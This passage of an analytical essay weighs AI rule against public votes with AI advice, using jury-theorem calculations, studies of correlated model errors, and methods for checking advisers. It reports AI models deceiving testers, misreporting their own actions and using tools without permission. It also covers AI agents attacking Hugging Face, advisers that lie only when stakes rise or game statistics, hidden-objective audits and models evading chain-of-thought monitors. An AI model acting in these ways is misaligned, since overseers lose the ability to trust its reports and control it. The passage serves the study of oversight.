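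Suppose the AI with odds of 99 to 1 disagrees with a majority of voters who each have odds of 1.5 to 1. The majority needs a lead of 12 voters to outweigh the AI, because 1.5¹² gives odds of about 130 to 1, while a lead of 11 gives only about 86 to 1. The table shows the lead that voters would need against AIs of different accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Lead needed if voters are right 51% of the time | If 60% | If 70% |
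|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55 | 6 | 3 |
| 99% | 115 | 12 | 6 |
| 99.99% | 231 | 23 | 11 |

Only the lead matters, so a vote of 56 to 44 is as strong as one of 12 to 0. An AI with a hundredth of the error rate gets only about twice the weight.

On these assumptions, the public would almost always outweigh the AI. Among 10,001 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority's expected lead is about 2,000 votes, and the odds that a majority that large is right would be more than 10³⁵⁰ to 1. Nobody should be that confident in an election result. The mistake is assuming that voters judge independently, which is the only one of the two assumptions that Berend and Kontorovich call truly restrictive.

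The rule also requires us to know how competent everyone is. Berend and Kontorovich point out that when we have to estimate competence from past performance, no single rule is best in every case. One cautious method for short records weights each judge by estimated competence minus one half. The AI's weight would then be 0.49 and each voter's 0.1, so five voters could outweigh it. This method can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert.

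It takes a very long record to justify giving a very accurate AI's judgment its full weight. An AI that is right 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake, so a perfect score on 300 questions is fairly good evidence that an AI is more than 99% accurate. Equally good evidence that it is more than 99.99% accurate would take a perfect score on about 30,000 questions. The questions also have to resemble the decision at hand. Finding enough of them may be feasible for medical scans, but there are far fewer than 30,000 past constitutions to test an AI on.

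### When the crowd shares its evidence

In an earlier example, the majority of a group of voters who all relied on the same evidence could be right at most 90% of the time, because that evidence misled them in 10% of cases. Even if ten million of them vote, the odds that their majority is right are at most 9 to 1. A lead of five or six votes among independent voters who are each right 60% of the time would justify about the same odds. The majority can therefore never outweigh an AI whose odds of being right are 99 to 1.

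If the AI's errors are independent of the crowd's, the AI is right and the crowd wrong with probability 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. The AI is wrong and the crowd right with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. So when they disagree, the odds are 11 to 1 that the AI is right.

Dependence between the AI's errors and the crowd's hardly improves the crowd's odds. If the two were never wrong about the same question, the odds would still be 10 to 1 in the AI's favour (0.1 to 0.01). If they tend to be wrong together, the odds rise above 11 to 1 because the crowd catches fewer of the AI's mistakes, and it catches none if the AI is wrong only when the crowd is too.

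A landslide wouldn't change this. In the earlier example, about 70% of voters choose the same option whether the evidence is good or misleading, so no one can tell from the size of the majority which kind of evidence they had.

Ten million people with the same evidence cannot outweigh the AI, but three large groups of equal size can if each relies on a separate source and the sources mislead independently, each in 10% of cases. The odds that each group's majority is right are then 9 to 1. If all three majorities oppose the AI, their combined odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, so the crowd is about 7 times as likely as the AI to be right. If only two oppose the AI and the third agrees with it, the AI is still 11 times as likely to be right.

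These calculations assume that the AI made its recommendation without knowing how the crowd would vote. An AI that had first read a reliable poll would already have taken the public's opinion into account. If it was still right 99% of the time when it disagreed with the poll, adding the votes afterwards would count the same evidence twice.

An AI with an average accuracy of 99% can also be much less accurate on some kinds of question. Suppose it is right 99.8% of the time on 98% of questions, but only 60% of the time on the other 2%, which depend on unrecorded local facts, such as which clinic site floods. A crowd that is right 90% of the time on these local questions deserves more weight there, and when the two disagree the odds favour the crowd by 6 to 1. Following the crowd on local questions and the AI on the rest would raise overall accuracy to about 99.6%, but somebody has to recognise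 which questions are local. If the AI gives honest and accurate estimates of its own confidence, a low estimate would be a useful sign.

### One adviser for everybody

The comparison so far has assumed that the crowd and the AI judge separately. Under broad choice with AI advice, many voters would consult the AI before voting, and some would simply adopt its answer.

Suppose a fraction π of a large electorate defers to the same AI, and everyone else judges independently with competence p. When the AI is wrong, the share of correct votes is (1 − π)p. The majority is then right only if this exceeds one half, which requires

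π < 1 − 1/(2p)

With p at 0.6, the limit is one sixth. If more than a sixth of voters defer, the majority is right exactly when the AI is right, so the referendum always has the same result as AI rule, even though up to five sixths of the voters made up their own minds. With p at 0.51, the limit is only about 2%.

This is a version of a much older model, in which voters copy an opinion leader. Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced it in 1989, with a leader exactly as competent as the voters. Braha and de Aguiar explain in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) that this early work already showed that one very influential source can limit the accuracy of a group of any size. In *Courts of many minds* (2012), Spiekermann and Goodin applied the jury theorem to opinion leaders' influence on how the public interprets a constitution. According to Karge, they allowed the leader to be better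 or worse than the voters and identified the point at which a large majority stops being reliable. Karge's own theorem covers more than two options and guarantees that a large electorate will succeed, however bad the leader, if the share who copy is below Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is the voters' margin of competence. For two options and p = 0.6, Δp is 0.2 and the limit is again one sixth.

An accurate leader's influence can be almost impossible to detect from correlations between votes. Karge shows that the covariance between any two votes is π² × p̂(1 − p̂), where π is the probability that a voter copies the leader and p̂ is the leader's competence. If a sixth of voters copy an AI that is right 99% of the time, and the rest are right 60% of the time, the correlation between two votes is only about 0.001. The correlation is so low because the AI is rarely wrong, but when it is, all of its followers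 are wrong too. So a survey that found almost no correlation between voters would not show that they could correct the AI.

The 2023 paper *Are good leaders truly good?* argues that the jury theorem can fail because a leader is reliable, and treats this as a paradox for epistemic democracy. But a group's accuracy can fail to approach certainty without getting worse. If voters would otherwise be independent, deferring to an AI that is right 99% of the time lowers a large majority's accuracy from nearly 100% to 99%. But if they share evidence that misleads them in 10% of cases, deferring can raise their accuracy from 90% to 99%.

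The table compares the electorate that shares one source and the electorate divided among three. Voters who don't copy the AI are right 70% of the time when their source is good and 30% of the time when it misleads them. The AI is right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent of the sources' errors.

| Share of voters who copy the AI | Majority's accuracy with one shared source | With three independent sources |
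|---|---|---|
| Less than about 12% | 90% | 97.2% |
| About 12% to 28% | 90% | 99.6% |
| More than about 29% | 99% | 99% |

With one source, the majority follows either the source or the AI, so it can't do better than the more accurate of the two. With three sources, the majority does better than both the AI and the sources when the number of people who follow the AI is in a middle range. The AI's followers can then decide the vote when two sources mislead people, but not when all three sources contradict the AI. In this range, an ordinary vote gives the same result as the log-odds rule.

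This reduces the error rate from 1% to about 0.4%, which is a real advantage of broad choice over AI rule. But the advantage disappears once more than about 29% of the population copies the AI. Nobody chooses that share, and people who find that the AI is nearly always right have good reason to copy it more. The advantage also depends on the three sources staying independent, which they won't if journalists and scientists rely on the same AI as the voters.

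The structure of people's social connections may also affect how accurate a majority is. In Braha and de Aguiar's simulations, voters start with no knowledge and repeatedly imitate or oppose the people they meet, while a few committed leaders never change their minds. Votes were more correlated and majorities less accurate in networks dominated by a few highly connected people than in networks where people mostly dealt with those near them. An AI that everybody consults would be better connected than any person in those simulations. However, the model leaves out the exchange of evidence, so it can't show what happens when an adviser gives good reasons.

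### Panels of AI advisers

A government or a voter could consult several AIs instead of one. If 11 AIs were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 99.97% of the time. But people who consult a panel see the AIs' disagreements as well as the majority's answer.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often this happens. They define visible dissent as at least two advisers on each side. With K independent advisers of accuracy p, and q = 1 − p, its probability is

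1 − q^(K − 1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K − 1) × (Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel is visibly divided, with at least two advisers on each side, about 61% of the time. A public that took division as a sign of failure would often reject good advice.

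As a panel grows, both a correct majority and visible dissent become almost certain. If each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq) and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p. These factors are equal when p = 4q, which means an accuracy of 0.8. Below that accuracy, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, first with 6 advisers at an accuracy of 0.6, 14 at 0.7, and 32 at 0.75. At 0.8 or above, visible dissent never becomes the more likely of the two.

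Panels of weaker advisers can still be useful despite the boundary, because a divided panel can have a correct majority. But a narrow split is a good reason for less confidence. Among 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. After an 8–6 split, the log-odds rule puts the odds that the majority is right at (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, so it is right only about 85% of the time.

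Agreement among AI advisers is more likely to mislead if they share their errors. Three independent AIs that are each right 90% of the time would all be wrong only once in 1,000 questions. If they always made the same mistakes, they would all be wrong once in 10. In both cases, a user would see three AIs giving the same answer. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often real panels split with how often independent ones would. If real panels split less often, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, that would be evidence that the advisers are making the same mistakes.

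Current models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one large collection of results, every pair did so more often than chance would predict, and in another, 97.5% of pairs did. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design agreed more on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, which weakens the hope that better AIs will correct one another. These are older models, and the trend may not continue up to superintelligence, but this evidence doesn't suggest that greater accuracy makes errors more independent.

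*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of benchmark questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the group in a sense knew the answers. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because on questions with four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right almost 99% of the time.

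A tempting wrong answer can also make models agree even if they have little else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with the level expected from the other models' answers to the same question. This helps separate a flaw shared by two models from a question that misleads nearly all models, but both do the same harm to a voter who wants the right answer.

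*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. The paper gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the errors of equally good forecasters have a pairwise correlation of r, averaging any number of them can be no more accurate than averaging 1/r independent ones. A correlation of 0.77 gives a limit of about 1.3, so averaging a thousand such AIs would be little more accurate than using one. A correlation of 0.2, the middle of the human range, gives a limit of 5.

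The comparison with people is imperfect because the human range comes from earlier research on different questions. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction, which could explain part of the models' correlation. Newer models have also replaced the three in the study. Still, the gap is large enough that a government should be wary of treating three AIs as three independent opinions.

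Letting members abstain can also improve a panel. In the jury theorem in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026), agents answer practice questions and learn how often they are right. They then vote on the real question only if they are confident enough that their accuracy exceeds one half. An agent that began with no opinion about its ability and got three of five practice questions right would be about 66% confident that its accuracy exceeds one half. It would vote if the rules required 50% confidence and abstain if they required 75%. Karge proves that a large group can still become almost certain to be right under this procedure, and derives a minimum chance of success for smaller groups.

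In an invented example, three agents are right 80% of the time and four are right 40% of the time. If all seven vote, the majority is right about 66% of the time. If the four weaker agents abstain, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Abstention is a crude form of log-odds weighting, since it gives some agents a weight of zero and all the others the same weight.

This procedure removes incompetent agents but not shared errors. Karge assumes that the agents judge independently and that the real question comes from the same population as the practice questions. Fifteen AIs that did well in practice would all vote, and could all choose the same plausible wrong answer.

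### Whether people can improve on the AI

The case for including people is strongest when their errors differ from the AI's, even if the people are less accurate. In 2026, an AI won the forecasting website Metaculus's seasonal Cup for the first time. Winning one season is partly luck, and beating each of the other entrants is easier than beating their combined forecast. But it would be unwise to assume that even good human forecasters will stay ahead of AI.

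They don't need to stay ahead to be useful. Suppose the AI's typical error in estimating some quantity is half the size of the crowd's, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Adding the crowd's estimate, with the best possible weight, improves the result as long as the correlation between their errors is below

AI's typical error / crowd's typical error = 0.5

If the correlation is 0.2, the best weight for the crowd is about one seventh, which makes the average squared error about 9% lower than the AI's alone. A simple average would be a mistake even then, because it would give the crowd far too much weight. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is zero. If the AI's typical error falls to a tenth of the crowd's, the crowd deserves positive weight only if the correlation is below 0.1, which is at the bottom of the range reported between human forecasters. People can therefore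 remain useful to a better forecaster for some time, but the conditions become harder to meet as it improves.

Yes-or-no decisions leave less room for small contributions, since a less reliable opinion either changes the answer or has no effect. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time and a human 10% of the time. The correlation between their errors can't exceed about 0.3, which sounds modest, but at that level the human is wrong every time the AI is and so can't correct any of its errors.

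Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies, in which teams of humans and AIs on average did worse than the better member alone. Teams beat their better member in only about 30% of cases. These studies used AIs much weaker than today's. Stronger AIs would leave fewer errors for people to catch, so the results may overstate the value of human participation, although better ways of working together could make it more valuable.

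Guo and colleagues try to explain when teams of a human and an AI succeed. In their model, each member gives an answer and a level of confidence, and the team adopts one of the two answers. The team can beat its better member only if the members' errors are not too strongly correlated and their confidence helps to show which of them is right. In image-labelling tests with 16 categories, the highest error correlation at which teams still gained was about 0.20, close to the model's prediction of 0.19.

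Their general formula does not apply to a superintelligence, because they derive it for partners who are only slightly better than chance. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives a correlation limit of 3.2, though correlations cannot exceed 1. The paper's own explanation gives 0.8. The broader point, that a team needs members who make different errors and some way to tell who is right, does not depend on the formula.

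The model also covers only teams that choose between finished answers. People and AIs that discuss a question might do better than the model's limits allow, because together they could reach an answer that neither would have given alone.

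## Checking the adviser and arranging how its advice is used

All of these calculations depend on the assumptions that the AI's accuracy is known and that it reports its actual conclusions. A minister or a voter has to establish both, often without being able to follow the AI's reasoning.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined the human version of this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A layperson can't check an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. She can also ask whether other experts agree, listen to two experts debate, and find out who vouches for each one and what each stands to gain. People can adapt these checks to an AI by examining its track record, comparing its answers with those of separately built systems, assessing its arguments, and having outsiders audit it.

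Advice can be hard to follow because its reasoning is hidden or because people can't understand it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, but did not let it determine a sentence. The developer kept the method secret, and later research found the program no more accurate than untrained volunteers. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) calls the first problem opacity, which disclosure or better tools could remove, and the second incomprehensibility, which remains even when people can inspect every step. He expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage if it used only reasoning that people can follow. But a result can be easy to check even when the search for it was not, as with a proof that Lean can verify. The serious difficulty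 is advice that people can't test by either its reasoning or its results.

### Track records

A government can ask an AI thousands of questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the size of next month's harvest. By checking the AI's answers, the government can learn how skilled it is at questions of that kind, but little about its judgment on values.

A track record also provides little evidence of honesty when the stakes are much higher than in the tests. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90% chance that its adviser is skilled and honest, a 5% chance that it is honest but mediocre, and a 5% chance that it is skilled and will lie once a decision is important enough. The AI then answers 1,000 test questions almost perfectly. This rules out mediocrity, but a patient liar would have produced the same record as an honest expert. The chance that the adviser is a liar therefore rises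 slightly, from 5% to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and more questions of the same kind will never reduce it. Tests that resemble an important decision could reduce it, provided the AI can't tell them from a real one.

Rost adds that advice changes the world in which people judge it. If a country follows the AI's economic plan and grows, nobody sees how it would have done without the plan. An AI that understands the official statistics better than its overseers do could also aim for results that look good in them. The overseers could choose better measures, but judging which measures capture what people care about may take the ability they lack. Where a decision can be made district by district, following the advice in only some districts, chosen at random, would help people see what difference it made, but would not help with an AI that aims for good-looking statistics.

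A more capable model isn't necessarily more honest. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it used outside tools and services without asking permission. It is reassuring that OpenAI caught this before release. But such tests count only the deception they detect, so a model that lies more skilfully could get the same score as one that lies less often.

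### Agreement between separate systems

If two AIs contradict each other, even a voter who understands neither knows that at least one is wrong. Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, proposes consulting several models trained on different data, so that invented facts show up as inconsistencies. This should work well for detecting a made-up court case, because separate models are unlikely to invent the same one.

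Agreement between AI models is weaker evidence than contradiction, since the models share many errors. Separately built AIs could also share a bias because their developers have the same interests. All the large AI companies might gain, for example, if their models played down the dangers of AI. Agreement is the strongest evidence when somebody has verified that the systems had different training, different owners and no contact.

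### Arguments that laypeople can assess

A voter who can't check an expert's conclusion may still be able to judge a debate about it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue before a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested the idea with human experts. Judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read, with help from experts who had. They were right 84% of the time when two experts argued for opposite answers, and 74% of the time when one expert argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. But the experts could quote passages that the judges knew were genuine, and voters judging a debate about the effects of a new constitution would have no such text to rely on.

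An AI adviser that argues very well may persuade people whether or not it is right if nobody argues against it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, randomly recruited people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI models by about 13. The 56 debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by less than 7.

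The participants were poor judges of the accuracy of what they heard. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. These were short chats with strangers, and people who questioned an adviser for days might do better. Still, an adviser's success in convincing the public is very weak evidence that its advice is good.

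The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a person's, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An assembly could impose the same limit on its advisers, but members would then hear fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones.

### Independent audits

Auditors can look for evidence beyond the AI's answers and arguments, such as whether training rewarded deception. What they find depends heavily on what they can access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

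An audit can lower the risk that a track record leaves untouched. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an adviser is deceptive, and an audit would fail 80% of deceptive advisers and 10% of honest ones. If the adviser passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

If the audit would catch only 20% of deceptive advisers, the chance falls to 4.5%. Auditors can estimate their success rate by practising on models with aims that researchers planted, but those aims may be much easier to find than one that a superintelligence was trying to hide.

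On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether anyone would have noticed. These are the right questions to ask about an adviser that might deceive people over a long period.

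The terms restrict what the assessors can find and report. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons and will choose which staff Apollo can interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The programme is better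 than relying entirely on OpenAI's own tests, but assessors who depend on OpenAI for access are a weak safeguard against it.

Auditors may also need AI. Researchers who investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, spent six days at the company. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's. Better agents would improve the analysis, but someone would then have to audit those agents.

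One of an auditor's most useful sources is the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) offered some reassurance, since a model that can't control its working will find it hard to hide a plan there. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) was less optimistic. It measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

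Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their working in detail. It also reports that models with more control over their working were not always better at evading monitors, so the measures don't prove an intention to deceive. Cost is part of the problem, because a smaller model that writes more can sometimes match a larger one that writes less, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. A government that wanted a checkable adviser could choose to pay for the extra computing power.

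### How far people should defer

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber is hopeful about trustworthy AI advisers and asks whether they could help humanity avoid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors and progress accelerates. He imagines that people everywhere rely on advisers with reliable methods of finding the truth, and that the advisers share enough of these methods to trust one another's reasoning. If an intelligence explosion would be dangerous, the advisers would say so. People would also know that everyone else was getting the same warning, which could produce a worldwide majority for stopping the race. Governments could also see that their rivals understood the danger.

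This is an argument for making advisers widely available as well as accurate. If only one president hears a warning, a billion people can't learn from it that they agree. But Goldhaber assumes the advisers give good answers, and he lists several ways the plan could fail. Advisers might flatter their users or reflect their makers' interests, people might be unable to verify the advice, and reliance on it might gradually disempower them. Requiring advisers to share their methods could also backfire, because if they all had the same blind spot, people would know that they agreed but would all be wrong.

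Even good advice might leave people with nothing to decide. Suppose an AI adviser is better than people at every question, including when its own advice is likely to be mistaken. If someone thinks she has found a reason to reject the advice, the adviser can evaluate that reason better than she can, so she should defer to it about the objection too. Her deference then becomes unconditional, and the adviser in effect rules.

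The argument moves too quickly from the AI's ability to its honesty. People can't settle doubts about an adviser's honesty by asking it whether it is lying. But they can agree in advance on rules that take no special insight to apply, such as taking no irreversible step while two separately built advisers contradict each other or before an audit is complete. Under such rules, people would sometimes act too late on an honest AI's good advice. The rules are easiest to defend where waiting does little harm and a mistake would be permanent.

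Keeping the rules in place is the harder problem. Rost describes how a legislature that sees an AI perform well in one area may sensibly hand it another, and then another, until little remains for people to decide. Each step can be democratic. A crisis can speed this up, since people tend to approve an emergency measure that worked. Overlap between policy areas can also speed it up, because an AI in charge of preventing epidemics has good reasons to be involved in decisions about travel and housing.

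Rost mainly argues that people's checks on a superintelligence would fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still make it justify its decisions and can replace its leaders. Openness, justification and replacement all depend on overseers being able to judge performance, so where people can't do that, three checks may catch no more mistakes than one.

Rost discusses an AI with binding authority over a limited area and assumes it at least tries to do its job. Much of his case concerns legitimacy and domination, which the outcome-centred reading treats as secondary. But his point about failing checks still applies on that reading, because someone who cares only about results must be able to notice bad ones. Such failure is less worrying where people can verify results without understanding how the AI reached them. Rost suggests confining an AI's authority to such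 areas and having several AIs check one another.

### Machine advisers in an assembly

Špecián proposes that members of an elected assembly of several hundred people seek advice from language models instead of human experts, while only people deliberate and vote. He argues that the models are available at any hour, can explain technical findings in ordinary language, and can combine knowledge from several disciplines. Each member could also question an AI privately, whereas an expert's report or hearing gives everybody the same material. Members would get training in how to question the models, and the assembly could commission its own models with publicly approved rules.

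Špecián expects deliberation to expose many of the models' errors, and voting to cancel out the rest because they will be largely random. He is too optimistic about voting if members use the same or similar models, because their errors will then tend to coincide. His argument about values is more convincing. An adviser that selects and frames the facts can impose its makers' priorities without saying anything false, so he wants models to criticise one another's advice and write dissenting opinions. However, he assumes AI not much more capable than the models of 2024, and members may find it much harder to expose a superintelligence's errors in debate.

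### Rules for using the advice

Members could record their own judgments before they see any advice. Suppose 180 of 300 members prefer one clinic site, the AI recommends the other, and 270 then vote for the AI's choice. Comparing the two votes reveals that at least 150 members changed their minds after hearing one adviser, so the final vote reflects less independent support than it appears to. A large gap between the two votes could trigger a further hearing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested 199 people on choices about food. Those who had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it followed bad suggestions less often than those who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, but they liked these procedures less. People also tend to give their own first opinion too much weight, and may cling to a bad one once they have written it down.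 Keeping the first vote secret would at least spare them the embarrassment of changing their minds in public.

An assembly could also use several advisers and show members where the advisers disagree. This exposes some errors and makes it harder for one company to steer the result. But members may dismiss good advice because the advisers disagree, and whoever chooses the advisers or summarises their answers gains influence. Giving different advisers to different members would stop any one AI from swaying the whole assembly before discussion began. Some members would then get worse advice than others, so the assembly would need time to compare the advice.

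Randomly chosen citizens could question the advisers on the public's behalf. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, which already use a version of this procedure. A representative sample answers a poll, learns about the issue, discusses it in small groups and answers the poll again. The members have time to study that most voters lack, and they don't have to seek re-election. But they are inexperienced, and Špecián cites some evidence that politicians deliberate better than ordinary citizens. A few hundred people are also an easier target for a persuasive AI than a whole electorate.

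A delay before the final vote might protect members. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so a fading effect doesn't show that the advice was wrong. During the delay, members could look for evidence against the advice, and ideally they would have a written record of the reasons for it.

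### Mediating instead of recommending

An AI can also help people find a position they share without recommending one of its own. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how it works. Members of a small group, typically five people, each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several statements for the group, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A simulated election based on these predictions selects a statement. The members criticise it, and the machine then produces a revised version in the same way.

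The research involved 5,734 participants in Britain. They preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased. Groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The findings held up in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population. But 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were randomly chosen participants with no professional training.

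Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, worried that some minorities might be too small to influence a group's statement even if the decision affected them most. She also thought people lost the chance to explain their feelings to one another. The researchers did find that successful statements included dissenting views, so the machine didn't just repeat the majority's opinion. But the machine didn't check facts, and a group can agree on something false. Mediation is therefore much better suited to finding a clinic timetable that everyone can accept than to working out whether the site floods.

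Revel and Pénigaud object to treating such statements as the will of the people. They argue that a group has no single will to measure, and that the result depends on design choices such as how the system defines agreement. They would use AI summaries to help people see where they stand, and they warn against making the results binding. They propose "AI reflectors" that would prompt people to think through their views and then report irreconcilable disagreements as well as common ground. A mediator that writes all the candidate statements still has considerable power, because members can't choose a compromise that it never drafts.

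Some later work leaves more of the choice to people. In 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in an online consultation, submitting ideas for their city and voting on one another's. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to summarise the results. Revel and Pénigaud also describe proposals that would leave people less of the choice, by simulating whole citizens' assemblies and using their conclusions to set the values of powerful AI systems. A simulated assembly could be quick and cheap, but it would have no real participants to report that it had misrepresented what people want.

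## Comparing who should hold the final decision

Checking an adviser lowers the risk of bad advice but doesn't remove it. The three arrangements for who makes the final decision distribute the remaining risk differently. If we care about outcomes, the best arrangement is the one with the highest long-run expected value, which weighs disasters in proportion to their size.

### The case for an artificial ruler

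Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans and more than 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 40% among Americans and 31% among Britons.

Some proposals would keep people fairly closely involved. The physicist César Hidalgo wants to give each citizen a bot, trained on their opinions, to negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. The writer Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy" that learns what people want from their journeys, purchases and searches. Lechterman shares Innerarity's doubts about inferring people's values from their behaviour, and objects that both plans leave out public debate.

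Lechterman's most radical case is the "algocrat", a system that reads everything anyone has digitised and then governs by its own judgment about justice and the common good. It can consider people's preferences but decides which ones deserve to count. He argues that anyone who defends democracy purely by its results would have to accept the algocrat, and even have a moral duty to install it, if it reliably governed better and nobody could hack or manipulate it.

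He thinks the argument from social equality may fail too. Giving one person more power than another can suggest that the second person matters less, but the algocrat isn't a member of society and wants no privileges. This seems right about the machine. But the people who built it, and any who could alter it or switch it off, would be members of society with unusual power over everyone else.

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or collectively. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* describes a common demographic objection to epistocracy, that politically knowledgeable people may have other characteristics that make their decisions worse. If most of them are rich, for example, they may overlook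 the needs of the poor.

If an AI meets Donahue's definition, no flaw of this kind can make it a worse judge than the public. But a government has to choose an actual system, which a particular company trained on particular data, and critics can ask whether that system meets the definition. The objection then becomes a reason to doubt that the AI is trustworthy, and the case for AI rule depends on how much doubt is acceptable.

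### How much confidence AI rule needs

Suppose AI rule is worth 100 if the AI is trustworthy and 0, the same as extinction, if it isn't. Broad choice with AI advice is worth 90 if the AI is trustworthy, because the public rejects some good advice, and 60 if it isn't, because the public also rejects some bad advice. If p is the probability that the AI is trustworthy, AI rule is better when

100p > 90p + 60(1 − p)

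This requires p to be above 6/7, or about 86%. The values are invented, but the threshold depends only on two differences between them. Let g be the amount by which AI rule beats broad choice when the AI is trustworthy, and l the amount by which it falls short when the AI isn't. AI rule is better if p is greater than l/(g + l). With the original figures, g is 10 and l is 60.

| Assumption | AI rule, if the AI is trustworthy / untrustworthy | Broad choice, if the AI is trustworthy / untrustworthy | Confidence that AI rule needs |
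|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 100 / 0 | 90 / 60 | 86% |
| The public rarely rejects good advice | 100 / 0 | 99 / 60 | 98% |
| The public often rejects good advice | 100 / 0 | 70 / 60 | 67% |
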